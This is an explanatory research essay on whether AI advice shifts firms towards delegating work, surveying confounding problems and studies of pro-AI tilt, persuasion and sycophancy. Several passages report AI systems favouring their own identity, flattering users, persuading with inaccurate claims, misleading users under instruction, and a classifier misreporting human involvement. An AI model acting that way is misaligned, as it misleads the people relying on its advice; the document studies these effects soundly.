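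Aral and colleagues then compared people who had a friend with the app to people who didn't. In the first two-week comparison, those with such a friend were about nine times as likely to adopt it as a randomly chosen group without one. But friends tend to be alike, which researchers call homophily, so people with adopter friends were already the sort of people who try new apps. Aral's team therefore matched each of them with someone who had no adopter friend but had been equally likely to have one, judging by 46 characteristics such as location, type of phone and the kinds of web pages they read. The ratio fell to about three. Across their comparisons, the usual methods had overstated friends' influence by 300–700%, and similarity explained more than half of the adoption that had looked contagious.

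The remaining 49.8% is an upper limit on influence, because matching removes only the similarities that someone has measured. Easley, Patacchini and colleagues (2020) found in *Multidimensional diffusion processes in dynamic online networks* that ignoring people's earlier adoption decisions also significantly overestimates peer influence. This suggests matching firms on their earlier software purchases when studying payments agents. The error for payment controls may differ greatly in size from the error for a free app, but it is probably in the same direction, since competing suppliers often share customers, accounting software and fraud risks.

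More data of the same kind would not solve the problem. Shalizi and Thomas (2010), in *Homophily and Contagion Are Generically Confounded in Observational Social Network Studies*, prove that influence and unmeasured similarity can't in general be separated by observation alone. Their argument can be put in terms of two finance directors, Anna and Ben, who became friends because both enjoy trying new software:

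1. Anna drops the sign-off, which is a clue that she likes new software.
2. Because she and Ben are friends, her taste is a clue to his.
3. Ben's taste makes him more likely to drop the sign-off himself.

Anna's decision therefore predicts Ben's later decision even if he never hears about it. Knowing what each of them did in earlier months doesn't remove the link. An investigator has to measure the shared taste itself, or at least the part that leads to friendships or to automation.

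One attempt to get around this uses one-sided relationships. If small suppliers watch the market leader but the leader doesn't watch them, influence should run only from the leader to the suppliers, whereas similarity should have equal effects in both directions. Shalizi and Thomas tested this on simulated networks of 400 people in which no one influenced anyone else. In about 77% of 5,000 runs, the estimated effect was still larger in the direction influence would have taken. This happened because the people named as friends differed systematically from those who named them, as market leaders differ from small suppliers.

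They also show that the opposite error is possible. In another simulation, people copied their friends' choices and had friends mostly of their own type, but their type had no effect on what they chose. After a while, type predicted choice anyway. Similarly, a researcher surveying suppliers might find that family-owned firms automate more and attribute this to the owners' priorities, when the firms had only copied one another.

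A shared cause can look like influence even among firms with nothing else in common. In one of Shalizi and Thomas's examples, two friends jump off the same bridge because it is collapsing under them. *Challenges to estimating contagion effects from observational data* (2017) calls this environmental confounding, and notes that people with social ties tend to share surroundings as well as traits. Similarly, a vendor that cuts its price or changes a default exposes all its customers to the same cause.

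### The reflection problem

Even an investigator who has measured everything relevant about each firm may be unable to tell whether firms follow the average behaviour of their trade, because that average consists of the firms' own decisions. *Identification of Endogenous Social Effects* (Manski, 1993) calls this the reflection problem. *Economic Analysis of Social Interactions* (Manski, 2000) compares it to seeing a person and their mirror image move at almost the same time and asking whether the image causes the person's movements or reflects them.

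A simple version of the model shows what goes wrong. Let *y* be the share of payments that a firm releases without sign-off, *m* the average share in its trade, and *z* a measure of how useful automation is to the firm. Leaving out random variation,

y = βm + γz,

where β is the weight that firms give to each other's behaviour and γ the weight they give to usefulness. If *z* is the same for every firm in a trade, all of them release the average share, so m = βm + γz and

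m = γz/(1 − β).

Suppose that in one trade usefulness is 0.3 and firms release 30% of payments without sign-off, while in another it is 0.6 and they release 60%. Firms would produce these figures if they ignored each other (β = 0, γ = 1), but also if they gave equal weight to the trade's average release rate and to usefulness (β = 0.5, γ = 0.5). Data from a hundred more trades with the same pattern would not distinguish the two cases.

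The choice matters for policy. A new rule that cut each firm's own inclination to automate by 10 percentage points would reduce delegation by 10 points if firms ignored each other. If they followed each other, it would reduce delegation by 20 points, because each firm that delegated less would encourage the others to do the same.

Differences between firms in the same trade can help. Timing can also help if firms respond to what others did last quarter, but the investigator must already know that the delay is a quarter and not a year. Firms may also respond to what their competitors are like, not only to what they do. A supplier might automate because its competitors are large and well run, whether or not those competitors had automated. Manski shows that these two kinds of response can't be told apart in the standard linear model.

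All this assumes that the investigator knows which firms each firm compares itself with. The kitchen-equipment firm's finance director might compare her firm with other kitchen suppliers, with companies that use the same accounting software, or with the firm her husband works for. Manski calls the problem "insurmountable" when the investigator doesn't know. However the investigator groups the firms, each group's average will match its members' behaviour, because it is calculated from that behaviour. The investigator therefore can't use data on behaviour alone to prove a guess about the groups wrong.

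### The reasons people give

It would be much easier to ask the finance director why she dropped the sign-off, but *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) gives reasons to be careful with her answer. In one of its studies, 52 passersby judged which of four identical pairs of stockings was the best quality. They preferred the pair on the far right to the one on the far left by almost four to one. Nobody mentioned position when explaining their choice, and when the researchers asked about it, nearly everyone denied that it had mattered.

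Another of their experiments is closer to using a chatbot. Students memorised pairs of words, such as "ocean" and "moon", and later had to name a detergent. For this pair, the expected answer was the brand name Tide. On average, memorising related pairs doubled the share of students who gave the expected word, from 10% to 20%. Nearly all the students could still recall the pairs, but they almost never gave them as a reason. They said that Tide was the best-known brand, or that their mother used it. A finance director might likewise remember asking a chatbot about payments without realising that its answer had affected her decision.

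Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people explain their choices by working out what would plausibly have caused them. Their explanations are accurate when the real cause is both noticeable and plausible. Executives are therefore more likely to cite a competitor's lower prices than a reassuring phrase in a monthly summary, so surveys of them may overstate market causes and understate AI influence even if everyone answers honestly. The opposite mistake is also possible. In a study where a power saw was running outside while people watched a film, 55% said the noise had lowered their ratings, though it had no detectable effect. Similarly, a director who had a memorable conversation with a chatbot could credit it with a decision she had already made.

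This evidence is limited because Nisbett and Wilson deliberately looked for situations in which they expected people to be wrong. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2006) also observed, in *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know*, that no research programme was then continuing the work, despite its fame. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) disputes the sceptical lesson that people often draw from the stockings, arguing that such readings pick the wrong targets of introspection. A finance director who spends weeks on a decision and discusses it with colleagues may well know more about her reasons than a passerby choosing between identical stockings.

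However, the written record of her decision is a doubtful check if she asks a chatbot to draft the paper explaining it to the board. The draft may cite efficiency and competition because such papers usually do. She finds these reasons sensible, adopts them in good faith and repeats them to a researcher who interviews her a year later.

People are better at reporting what they expect than why they acted. Manski found that survey respondents give coherent and useful answers about their expectations, although economists had long distrusted such questions. Asking the director in January how likely she thinks her main competitor is to automate would be more informative than asking her in June why she automated.

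### Who holds the records

The companies that sell AI systems hold the best records of what those systems tell people. Anthropic could follow a fixed group of accounts to check whether cautious users leave, but outsiders can't do this with the published averages. To protect privacy, even Anthropic's own researchers could not read the underlying conversations, so Claude did much of the classifying, including deciding why users had interrupted it. Anthropic found that Claude sometimes reported that a person was involved in an action when no one was, and treats the resulting figures for human involvement as upper limits.

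A vendor also sees only part of what happens. When customers build their own products on Anthropic's models, Anthropic can't reliably link separate requests into a single session, and a person may later review the agent's work without this appearing in Anthropic's data. Its logs also don't cover agents built on other companies' models. Software development accounts for nearly half of agent activity among customers who build on Anthropic's models, and finance for no more than a few percent. Code is easier to test than a payment, so trust may grow differently in an accounts department.

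In the kitchen-equipment firm's case, the payments vendor has the agent's log and another company has the finance director's conversation with the chatbot. Neither knows the firm's wage bill or which competitor she was worried about. Even if both published everything they had, an investigator would still have to ask the firm about the commercial pressures it faced, and some of the answer would come from the director's memory.

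## What AI systems recommend about using AI

Researchers have looked for pro-AI bias in chatbots by asking them for advice many times and counting the answers, which anyone can do without access to a vendor's logs. Even a chatbot that always recommends AI isn't biased if AI is always the best option, so a test needs an independent way to determine the right answer.

### Lists, salaries and degrees

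*Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models* (Trabelsi, Shaki and Kraus, 2026) reports three experiments on the same 11 models. In one, the researchers asked the models for five recommendations, strongest first, about investments, study, careers and start-ups. None of the 100 prompts, such as "What are the top 5 skills to learn right now?", mentioned AI. AI appeared in 75% of the lists, usually in first place. It was in about 99% of the lists on study and start-ups, 61% of those on careers and 41% of those on investments.

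Trabelsi and colleagues call this result prominence, not bias, because nobody knows how often AI ought to appear in such lists. AI might be a good skill to learn in 2026, for example. The wording of the prompts may also have raised the figure. Every prompt asked for the best or most promising options at present, and Trabelsi and colleagues cite other research finding that such wording makes models recommend AI more often.

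The other two experiments compared the models' answers with official records. One used US government records of jobs for which employers sought H-1B visas, which are for skilled foreign workers. The researchers matched 1,002 jobs with AI-related titles to 1,002 others in the same year, occupation, state, industry and wage level. On average, the models overestimated pay by 11.0% for the AI jobs and 3.5% for the others. The difference of 7.5 percentage points is the evidence of a tilt, since overestimating all salaries equally would be an error but not a tilt.

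They then took 495 pairs of these jobs and swapped only the titles. An AI-related title raised the estimated salary by 10.2%. Part of that increase was justified, because the AI jobs in these pairs did pay 2.7% more. Since 1.102/1.027 is about 1.073, the title made the estimates about 7% higher than the records support.

The records are an imperfect standard, however, because they give the "prevailing wage", the going rate for an occupation in an area, which employers of H-1B workers must at least match. If employers pay AI specialists further above that rate than other workers, some of the apparent tilt reflects real differences in pay.

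The experiment on degrees avoids this problem. The models estimated how many degrees and other credentials a college programme awarded in a given year, using a description of the programme, some facts about the college and, where it existed, the previous year's number. The researchers compared 304 yearly records of AI programmes with 304 from similar programmes in fields such as computer science and cybersecurity. Relative to the true numbers, the estimates for AI programmes were about 28% higher than those for the similar programmes. If the models correctly estimated 19 graduates for a computing programme, they would estimate about 25 for a similar AI programme that also had 19.

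General enthusiasm for technology can't easily explain this excess, because both groups of programmes teach computing. But the excess fell to about 15% among programmes with a record from the previous year, so the AI label may matter most when a model has little other information.

All 11 models leaned towards AI in both experiments with official records. For pay, the gap between AI jobs and other jobs ranged from 4.6 points with Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash to 18.9 with DeepSeek-V4-Flash. So a finance director who checks one chatbot's advice against another company's chatbot may get the same error from both.

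### People or software

Estimating salaries is very different from advising a firm to hand over work. *BiasLab* (Guey, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) came closer to testing such advice by asking ten models to agree or disagree that "AI-assisted hiring outperforms human-only hiring in identifying top candidates", and to do the same for the reverse claim. Each model answered 720 times across 12 languages. Every model favoured AI-assisted hiring on average, scoring between 0.29 and 1.04 on a scale from −2 (strongly for human-only hiring) to +2 (strongly for AI-assisted hiring).

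Many of the models rejected the claim favoring people more readily than they endorsed the claim favoring AI. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 scored only 0.07 for endorsing the statement that AI-assisted hiring was better, but 1.00 for rejecting the reverse. Reluctance to endorse any sweeping claim doesn't explain the overall result, because a model that rejected both statements equally would score zero.

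Guey and colleagues describe this as a preference rather than a bias, because they had no benchmark for which kind of hiring is better. "AI-assisted" hiring can still leave the decision to a person, so a model could favour it and also advise the kitchen-equipment firm to keep its sign-off on payments.

In *Language Models Exhibit Inconsistent Biases Towards Algorithmic Agents and Human Experts*, Bo, Mok and Anderson (2026) gave a model a prompt containing ten past predictions by a human expert and ten by an algorithm, along with the actual outcomes. The model then had to bet $100 on either the human or the algorithm. One predictor was right 90% of the time and the other 50%. The human was the more accurate predictor in half the trials, so a model that followed the evidence would have bet on the human half the time.

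In the original test, which researchers ran in mid-2024, the eight models bet on the algorithm more often than on the human in all six tasks. In the task about predicting students' performance, they bet on the algorithm 70% of the time. When the researchers described both predictors as algorithms, the models as a group favoured neither.

Yet when the researchers asked the same models to rate trustworthiness from 1 to 100 on 27 tasks, such as driving a truck and recommending music, every model rated human experts higher than software on average, by between 5 and 31 points. If the finance director had asked one of these models whether to trust software with her payments, it might have answered cautiously. A purchasing agent running on the same model might still have given work to software.

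In January 2026 Bo and colleagues repeated the tests with six newer models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The models' stated trust had moved towards software. Average ratings for the human and the algorithm were now nearly equal, but all six models rated the algorithm higher more often than chance would explain. Their bets had also become much more accurate. The researchers' regressions imply that in 2024 the smaller models bet on the better predictor about 31% of the time when it was the human and 78% when it was the algorithm. By 2026 those figures were about 93% and 98%, and the remaining gap could be due to chance (p = 0.06).

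### AI-written text and self-preference

AI agents increasingly read text that other AI systems wrote. A 2025 paper by Laurito and colleagues, cited by Trabelsi and colleagues, found that language models favour communications written by language models. A purchasing agent with this tendency might choose a supplier because a chatbot wrote its sales pitch. Business would then shift towards suppliers that use AI, even if nobody at the firm using the agent wanted that.

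Models also tend to favour themselves, or whichever model they have been told they are. In *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models*, Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji (2025) asked models to pair words such as "wonderful" and "terrible" with the names of AI models. On the ChatGPT website, GPT-4o paired nearly all the positive words with GPT. This preference disappeared in OpenAI's programming interface, where no instructions identified the model. It returned when the researchers added a line saying the model was ChatGPT. When the line said Gemini instead, GPT-4o favoured Gemini.

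The researchers then had GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash rate job candidates, security software and a hospital chatbot, each with some link to a particular AI model. The models favoured the option that matched their assigned identity about 66% of the time, and telling them to be neutral hardly changed this. The differences were often less than a quarter of a point on a seven-point scale. Because the experiments compared one AI model with another, they are more relevant to which payments agent a chatbot would recommend than to whether it would advise the firm to use one at all.

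### Advice to keep people and existing plans

Some evidence suggests that chatbots would advise against dropping the sign-off. In *Researchers Asked LLMs for Strategic Advice. They Got “Trendslop” in Return*, Romasanta, Thomas and Levina (2026) made seven leading models choose between opposed business strategies. One choice was between automation, which they defined as replacing human labour with technology, and augmentation, which means using technology to extend what existing staff can do. The models consistently chose augmentation.

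The researchers then ran more than 15,000 trials on ChatGPT with different prompts. They reversed the order of the options, asked for pros and cons, and promised a reward for success. None of this reduced the share of answers favouring augmentation by as much as 2%. In another 15,000 trials, they described different kinds of company, from a tech start-up to a traditional construction firm. Adding this context moved the answers by 11% on average across all the strategic choices.

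If this preference carries over to payments, a chatbot would tell the finance director to let the agent flag suspicious invoices while she makes the final decision. The preference is good evidence against a general push towards delegation, but weaker evidence against a pro-AI tilt. Both strategies use technology, and a model could exaggerate how much AI helps staff while advising against replacing them. When ChatGPT didn't have to choose between the strategies, it often recommended both. For the firm, that might mean releasing small payments automatically and reviewing large ones, which is still partial delegation.

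Romasanta and colleagues call the preference a bias because the models gave much the same answer to very different companies. They did not show that augmentation was the wrong choice for any of the companies, so this result has the same limitation as the one on AI-assisted hiring.

Chatbots may also be reluctant to recommend change of any kind. The University of Waterloo's *AI chatbots hesitant to recommend change* (2026) describes a test of 11 models with nearly 55,000 prompts. When researchers asked whether to proceed with a policy plan, the models answered yes 70% of the time if the plan was already in place and 34% if it was new. The study covered climate-related choices about cars, recipes, home heating and public policy, among others. The preference for existing policy could be weaker in questions about accounting software, because models were trained on a lot of text about the benefits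 of upgrading.

If the same tendency applies to payments, it would first slow delegation and later help preserve it. A chatbot would tend not to recommend dropping a sign-off that the firm has used for years. Once the firm had dropped it, paying without sign-off would be the existing plan, and the chatbot would tend not to recommend restoring the sign-off.

The way the finance director phrases her question could therefore matter more than any general attitude to AI. These are guesses from results in other settings:

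| Question to the chatbot | Nearest result | Likely lean |
|---|---|---|
| What are the best ways to improve our accounts department right now? | AI tops most open-ended lists | Towards AI |
| Given their records, is the agent or the clerk better at spotting bad invoices? | Newer models usually find the better predictor | Little or none |
| Should the agent replace my check or help me with it? | Models choose augmentation | Keep the sign-off |
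| Should we go ahead with our new plan to drop the sign-off? | Models back 34% of new plans | Keep the sign-off |
| Should we go on paying without sign-off, as we have since March? | Models back 70% of existing plans | Stay without it |

### Where a tilt could come from

The simplest explanation for models' pro-AI tilt is their training text. Trabelsi and colleagues suggest that public discussion increasingly links AI with growth and innovation. Romasanta and colleagues similarly attribute the preference for augmentation to word associations, which are pleasant for "augmentation" and unpleasant for "automation". A model could therefore learn from the same articles both to praise AI and to advise against replacing people with it.

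Shared training text would also explain why competing companies' models make similar errors. *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (Khan, Amani and colleagues, 2026) found a comparable pattern in how models choose between news outlets, journals and online shops. Models with strong preferences tended to agree in their rankings, possibly because they had learned from much of the same web text. The effect could grow as chatbots' writing spreads across the web and later models learn from it.

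A model's identity as an AI assistant may also contribute to the tilt. Companies often begin a chatbot's hidden instructions by telling it what it is, and the self-preference experiments show that one such line can change a model's ratings. But the prompts in the salary and degree experiments never told the models that they were AI, and the tilt appeared anyway. The models could still have learned to associate themselves with AI during training. Researchers could test the effect of identity by telling a model in some trials that it is a human accountant and in others that it is an AI assistant, then comparing its estimates.

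Training on people's ratings could strengthen a model's tilt toward recommending AI if raters like ambitious, forward-looking answers. A developer could check this by testing the same model before and after that training. Khan and colleagues made a related comparison between two models that shared a base model but had different later training, and found that their preferences among sources differed markedly.

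The companies that develop these models also benefit when customers buy more AI. There is no developer without this interest to compare them with, but the errors seem to come more from enthusiasm about AI in the training text than from an effort to sell it. For example, overestimating the number of AI graduates does not help a vendor make a sale. Swapping job titles also had a similar effect on open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and on closed ones (10.5% and 9.5%). Commercial interest could still help a bias toward AI persist, because a company has less reason to look for errors that make its product look good.

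### From answers to decisions

The newest models named in these studies date from mid-2026, and there is little sign that the tilt was fading by then. In the salary experiment, the gap was 4.6 points for Meta's Llama-3.3-70B, the oldest model, 7.4 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra and 8.0 for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5. This doesn't show that the tilt was growing, because the models differ in much besides age. Given the change in betting between 2024 and 2026, any of these figures may no longer hold for the models in use in December 2026.

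The test conditions also differed from ordinary use. Trabelsi and colleagues turned off or minimised step-by-step reasoning where they could, gave the models no web search, and asked for each salary as a single number. A chatbot that looked up real salaries first might make smaller errors.

None of these studies measured whether anyone delegated more as a result. Even a consistent bias might change few decisions. Suppose the 7% excess in the salary estimates carried over to estimates of what automation saves. The finance director's checks cost about $40,000 a year, and a chatbot would estimate that dropping them saves nearly $43,000. The exaggeration would change her decision only if she expected the extra fraud to cost between those two amounts. If 100 similar firms had expected losses spread evenly between zero and $100,000, it would change the decision at about three of them.

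Leaving out a risk could have a much larger effect. If the chatbot gave the correct saving but did not mention fraud, dropping the checks would look profitable to all 100 firms, including the 60 whose expected losses exceed $40,000. The experiments tested models' estimates, ratings and choices, but not whether their advice left out the risks.

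## Whether AI advice changes what people delegate

Slanted advice from a chatbot can increase delegation only if somebody asks for it, the answer favours delegating, it changes that person's mind, and the decision takes effect. At the kitchen-equipment firm, the finance director may never ask. If she does, several of the tests of models' advice suggest that the chatbot may tell her to keep the sign-off. She may also disagree with its advice. Even if it convinces her to delegate, the firm's auditors or bank may refuse to let payments go out unchecked.

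Many executives use AI every week, but Yotzov and colleagues' survey doesn't show how many ask it about delegating. Researchers have documented that models' estimates tend to favor AI, but they have little evidence on whether models' advice about handing over work does too. They know much more about whether AI can change people's minds.

### The persuasion rate

DellaVigna and Gentzkow (2010), in *Persuasion*, compare studies of advertising, election campaigns and fundraising by calculating a persuasion rate for each. This is the percentage of people who change their behaviour, among those who receive a message and would not have acted without it. If researchers send a message to a treatment group *T* and compare it with a control group *C*, the rate is

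f = 100 × (y<sub>T</sub> − y<sub>C</sub>)/(e<sub>T</sub> − e<sub>C</sub>) × 1/(1 − y<sub>0</sub>).

Here *y* is the share of each group that acts, *e* is the share that receives the message, and *y*<sub>0</sub> is the share that would act if nobody received it.

Suppose 30% of firms drop the sign-off without advice and 44% drop it with advice. Suppose also that every firm in the advised group reads the advice and no other firm does. The advice then raises the share of firms dropping the sign-off by 14 percentage points. Since 30% would have dropped it anyway, the advice could persuade only the other 70%, so the persuasion rate is 14/70, or 20%. If only half the advised group had read the advice, the same 14-point increase would imply a rate of 40%.

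A persuasion rate of 20% would be high for an ordinary campaign. In a 1998 election in New Haven, the rate was 15.6% for door-to-door canvassing and about 1% for postcards. DellaVigna and Gentzkow warn that the rate varies with the quality of the message, who sends it and what the audience already believes.

*Identifying the Effect of Persuasion*, a later paper, shows that the usual formula often overstates the true rate. This can happen when the people who read a message differ from those who don't. Suppose 50 of 100 directors read the advice, and only five of those 50 would have dropped the sign-off without it. That leaves 45 readers whom the advice could persuade. If it persuaded 14 of them, the true rate is 31%, not the 40% the formula gives.

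The persuasion rate also differs from AI-driven influence, because even a chatbot that told directors only the truth would persuade some of them. In the earlier example, 20 firms in 100 dropped the sign-off with no advice, 35 after an accurate account and 50 after the chatbot's actual advice. Compared with no advice, the chatbot's persuasion rate is 30/80, or 38%. AI-driven influence is measured against accurate advice instead, which gives a rate of 15/65, or 23%.

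Even a persuasive chatbot may have a small overall effect. Suppose that, across 100 firms, 60 directors ask a chatbot about the sign-off and 50 of them get an answer in favour of dropping it. Fifteen of those 50 would have dropped it anyway. At a persuasion rate of 20%, the advice persuades seven of the other 35. If auditors or banks stop two of those seven, the advice changes the outcome at five firms.

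### AI against expert persuaders

AI is now better than expert humans at changing people's minds in text conversations. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people. In most of them, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted with an AI system or a person trying to persuade them, and then rated their agreement again. A control group chatted with ChatGPT about something unrelated.

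The AI systems raised agreement by about 14 points more than the control conversation did. Elite debaters, four of them world champions, managed 8.3 points, although they had chosen the topics and been paid to research them. Forty-three of the debaters then practised against the AI and saw what it would have written in their place, which narrowed the gap to about four points. None of the 275 human persuaders in the first two experiments did better than the AI's average.

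Much of the AI's advantage seems to come from volume. It wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 in about a minute and a half. When limited to human length and speed, the AI did no better than the coached debaters. Persuaders who made more checkable claims tended to change people's views more, and inaccurate claims were about as strongly linked to persuasion as accurate ones. Participants mostly couldn't tell which claims were false. A finance director who gets a long answer full of savings figures might therefore find it convincing whether or not the figures are right.

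Most of this evidence concerns opinions, but one experiment measured an action. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to an AI system or a professional canvasser. Compared with the control conversation, the AI raised the average donation by 21 pence and the canvassers by 7 pence. Participants were deciding about real money, but giving away part of a pound is far easier than removing a financial control.

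The effects also faded. Five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and its effect on a new donation decision was no longer detectable after about four and a half months. The timing of a delegation decision therefore matters. If the finance director changes the agent's permissions on the afternoon of the conversation, they will stay changed after her enthusiasm fades, but if she has to wait six months for a board meeting, most of the effect may be gone.

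Hackenburg and colleagues instructed their models to persuade, which people don't usually do when they ask a general chatbot for advice. Their results are therefore a better guide to what the payments vendor could achieve with a help assistant trained to sell upgrades than to the effect of ordinary chatbot advice.

### Ordinary advice and real choices

Even chatbots that aren't meant to persuade tend to agree with the user, but this may distort decisions less than most researchers expected. Conlon and Schwardmann gave each of 1,500 people ten tasks from a set of 30, such as choosing investments or dividing money with a stranger. Participants first indicated which way they were leaning. Some then decided alone, and others chatted with either an ordinary AI model or one instructed to be more sycophantic.

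The ordinary model gave 63% more arguments for a participant's initial leaning than against it, yet it brought the choices of people with opposite leanings closer together by 0.22 standard deviations. The more sycophantic version brought them together less, but it did not push them further apart than people who had no chat. Conlon and Schwardmann asked 249 researchers to predict the result, and 82% expected AI advice to move people's choices further apart.

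Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that people expect some flattery, discount it, and still learn from the facts in the answer. In tasks with a correct answer, the ordinary model made people more accurate. A finance director who already wants to drop the sign-off might become less sure about dropping it after a conversation with the model, because even a flattering answer mentioned a type of fraud she hadn't considered.

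This is good evidence that sycophancy doesn't usually make people more extreme, but it doesn't count against an effect from pro-AI tilt, because the main measure is the gap between people with opposite leanings. If a chatbot moved every director ten points towards automation, the gap between enthusiasts and sceptics would stay the same.

*Personalized to Persuade* (Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang, 2026) reports an experiment on a decision more like the one about the sign-off. A fictional city wants an automated flood barrier, and experts recommend setting money aside for its risks, which would leave less for other services. The 407 participants decided whether to approve this budget, talked to an AI assistant that argued against the experts, and then decided again. The assistant was OpenAI's GPT-5.4, instructed to use the same arguments for everyone and not to recommend a decision.

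Most people who had approved the budget rejected it after the conversation. The researchers had expected warmth and personal touches to make the assistant more persuasive, so some versions praised the user's questions and added emojis, and some explained the arguments through the user's job or hobbies. Either change alone made the assistant less persuasive, as measured by people's confidence in the experts. A version with both was about as persuasive as the plain one. Neither change had a detectable effect on people's decisions, so measuring only confidence would have given a misleading picture of what they would do.

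The result suggests that an AI assistant can talk people out of a safeguard without being charming or telling them to drop it. But every participant heard from the assistant, so the experiment doesn't show how many would have changed their answer just because someone asked them twice. The participants also knew nothing about the city beyond what they had just read, whereas the finance director knows her suppliers and would have to deal with any fraud.

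### Learning from an adviser's mistakes

Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, found that people keep listening to an adviser that is usually wrong unless somebody tells them it was wrong. Participants answered questions about science, logic and probability, discussed five of them with an adviser, and could then change their answers. In most of the experiments, the researchers compared an AI assistant that argued only for correct answers with one that argued only for incorrect ones.

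When participants learned the right answer after each conversation, they followed the helpful assistant 67% of the time and the unhelpful one 21%. Without this feedback, they followed the helpful assistant 38% of the time and the unhelpful one 48%.

Feedback did not fully protect people who were unsure of themselves. In the first experiment, with 123 students, an assistant that had been wrong four times in a row still won over 61% of them on a final question, chosen from those they had been least confident about. About 40% would have switched by chance. The students noticed that the assistant was often wrong, but couldn't tell whether it was making mistakes or had instructions to mislead them. (It had instructions.)

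Feedback on payment errors is uneven. A supplier who isn't paid will call within days, but one who is paid twice may say nothing, and a fake supplier won't complain. The finance director would therefore hear about missed payments quickly but would be slower to learn of the errors that cost her firm most. If she learns of those errors mainly from the agent's monthly summary, her situation is close to the condition without feedback.

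The experiments measured reliance, the share of decisions that follow the AI's advice. Following an answer to a physics puzzle is not delegation, because the participants made every final decision themselves. But high reliance could shift real authority to an agent without any change in its permissions.

Advice can also affect how often people seek more of it. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) ran a three-week trial with 1,364 Americans. Those in the AI groups discussed personal matters every other day with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot. Participants still preferred to take personal problems to friends and family, but this preference was 0.37 points weaker on a seven-point scale among those who used the sycophantic chatbot than among those who used the neutral one. In a separate test with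 500 people, 55% most wanted to keep talking to the sycophantic chatbot, mainly because they felt it understood them.

These are small changes in stated preferences about personal advice, and participants did not spend less time with other people. But a chatbot that a finance director enjoys using would have more chances to influence her, including on questions she used to ask her accountant.

### Experiments on handing over decisions

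Wheeler and colleagues point out that delegating a whole task differs from taking advice, because the agent may also plan and carry out the actions. A few experiments measure whether people hand over decisions.

In *Choose Your Agent* (2026), players in a bargaining game chose on each turn whether to use AI. Each played one game with an adviser that suggested moves, one with a coach that commented on the player's own plan, and one with a delegate that chose and made the move. Players could read the delegate's reasons but couldn't veto its decision. The AI took about ten seconds to respond, or 18% of the time allowed for a turn. With the adviser or coach, that left players less time to review the response and write an offer, whereas the delegate made the move itself. A player short of time, like a finance director with 2,000 invoices to check, therefore had a reason to delegate that didn't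 depend on what the AI told them.

*Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026) found that people who believed more strongly beforehand that an AI would be right were much more likely to let it decide. Participants worked on grammar, travel and image questions, and the link was strongest for grammar. They also revised their beliefs in the right direction, but only about half as far as they should have under Bayes' rule, the standard formula for weighing evidence. If finance directors are similar, a chatbot that made the payments agent seem more accurate than it is would lead them to delegate more, and they would be too slow to correct that impression after a few reports of errors.

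*Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) asked participants which AI adviser they would consult, ask to draft something or allow to act on their behalf. The tasks were hypothetical, so participants risked nothing by choosing an adviser to act for them.

No published trial seems to have randomly varied what an AI system tells people about delegating and then recorded whether they handed over a decision. Existing studies show that AI can change beliefs, and that people who believe an AI system is accurate delegate more to it. But Hackenburg and colleagues changed beliefs about British policy, while the other study measured delegation on grammar questions. Multiplying the two effects to estimate how much AI advice changes what finance directors delegate would be little better than guessing. *The social consequences of AI delegation* also calls for stronger evidence on behaviour in the areas where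 people now turn to AI for advice.

### Real conversations with Claude

Some people let chatbots make decisions for them. Sharma and colleagues analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. They distinguished conversations that could disempower the user from those with signs that disempowerment had occurred, such as a user regretting following the advice.

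The category closest to delegation covers users who hand over decisions or actions that depend on their personal values. In one pattern, Claude wrote romantic messages with instructions on when to send them, and users appeared to send them word for word. Some later wrote that the message "wasn't me". Fewer than one conversation in a thousand showed severe potential for users to act against their own values in this way, and 0.018%, or about one in 5,500, showed signs that someone had actually done so. Signs that someone had adopted a distorted belief and acted on it appeared in 0.048%.

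These low rates probably miss many cases, since people who regret following a chatbot's advice may never go back and tell it. The most common severe problem, the potential to distort someone's beliefs, occurred in only 0.076% of conversations, but that would be 76,000 a day for a chatbot with 100 million daily conversations.

About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential to disempower the user, compared with less than 1% of those on software development. A question about approving invoices is probably more like the technical conversations, in which people have less reason to ask a chatbot what they should value.

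Users rated conversations more favourably when they had more potential to disempower them. Sharma and colleagues also tested a preference model, which scores possible answers during training. It sometimes scored such conversations higher too, even though developers had trained it to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. Training on approval may therefore fail to discourage disempowering behaviour even when the developer wants to prevent it.

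In conversations that users submitted as feedback, moderate or severe potential became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. The kind of people who send feedback may have changed, or users may have come to trust AI more. The study also has no comparison group of similar people who didn't use Claude. Someone who asks for a script may already have wanted somebody else to decide, and might otherwise have asked a friend.

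### The campaign to keep GPT-4o

Attachment to an AI system could also make people unwilling to give it up. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT when it launched GPT-5 in August 2025. Users protested on social media under the hashtag #Keep4o, and OpenAI restored the model within days. It retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, after more than 21,000 people had signed a petition to save it (Small, 2026, *OpenAI Just Killed the ChatGPT Model*).

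*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analysed 1,482 posts from the first nine days. About 27% expressed emotional attachment, such as by calling GPT-4o a companion, and 13% described depending on it for work. One person who used it as a partner in a creative business called its sudden removal a huge blow. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) covered 61,846 posts over eight months. Users' reasons for keeping GPT-4o included what they had gained from long use, doubts about its replacement, and objections to how OpenAI had made the decision.

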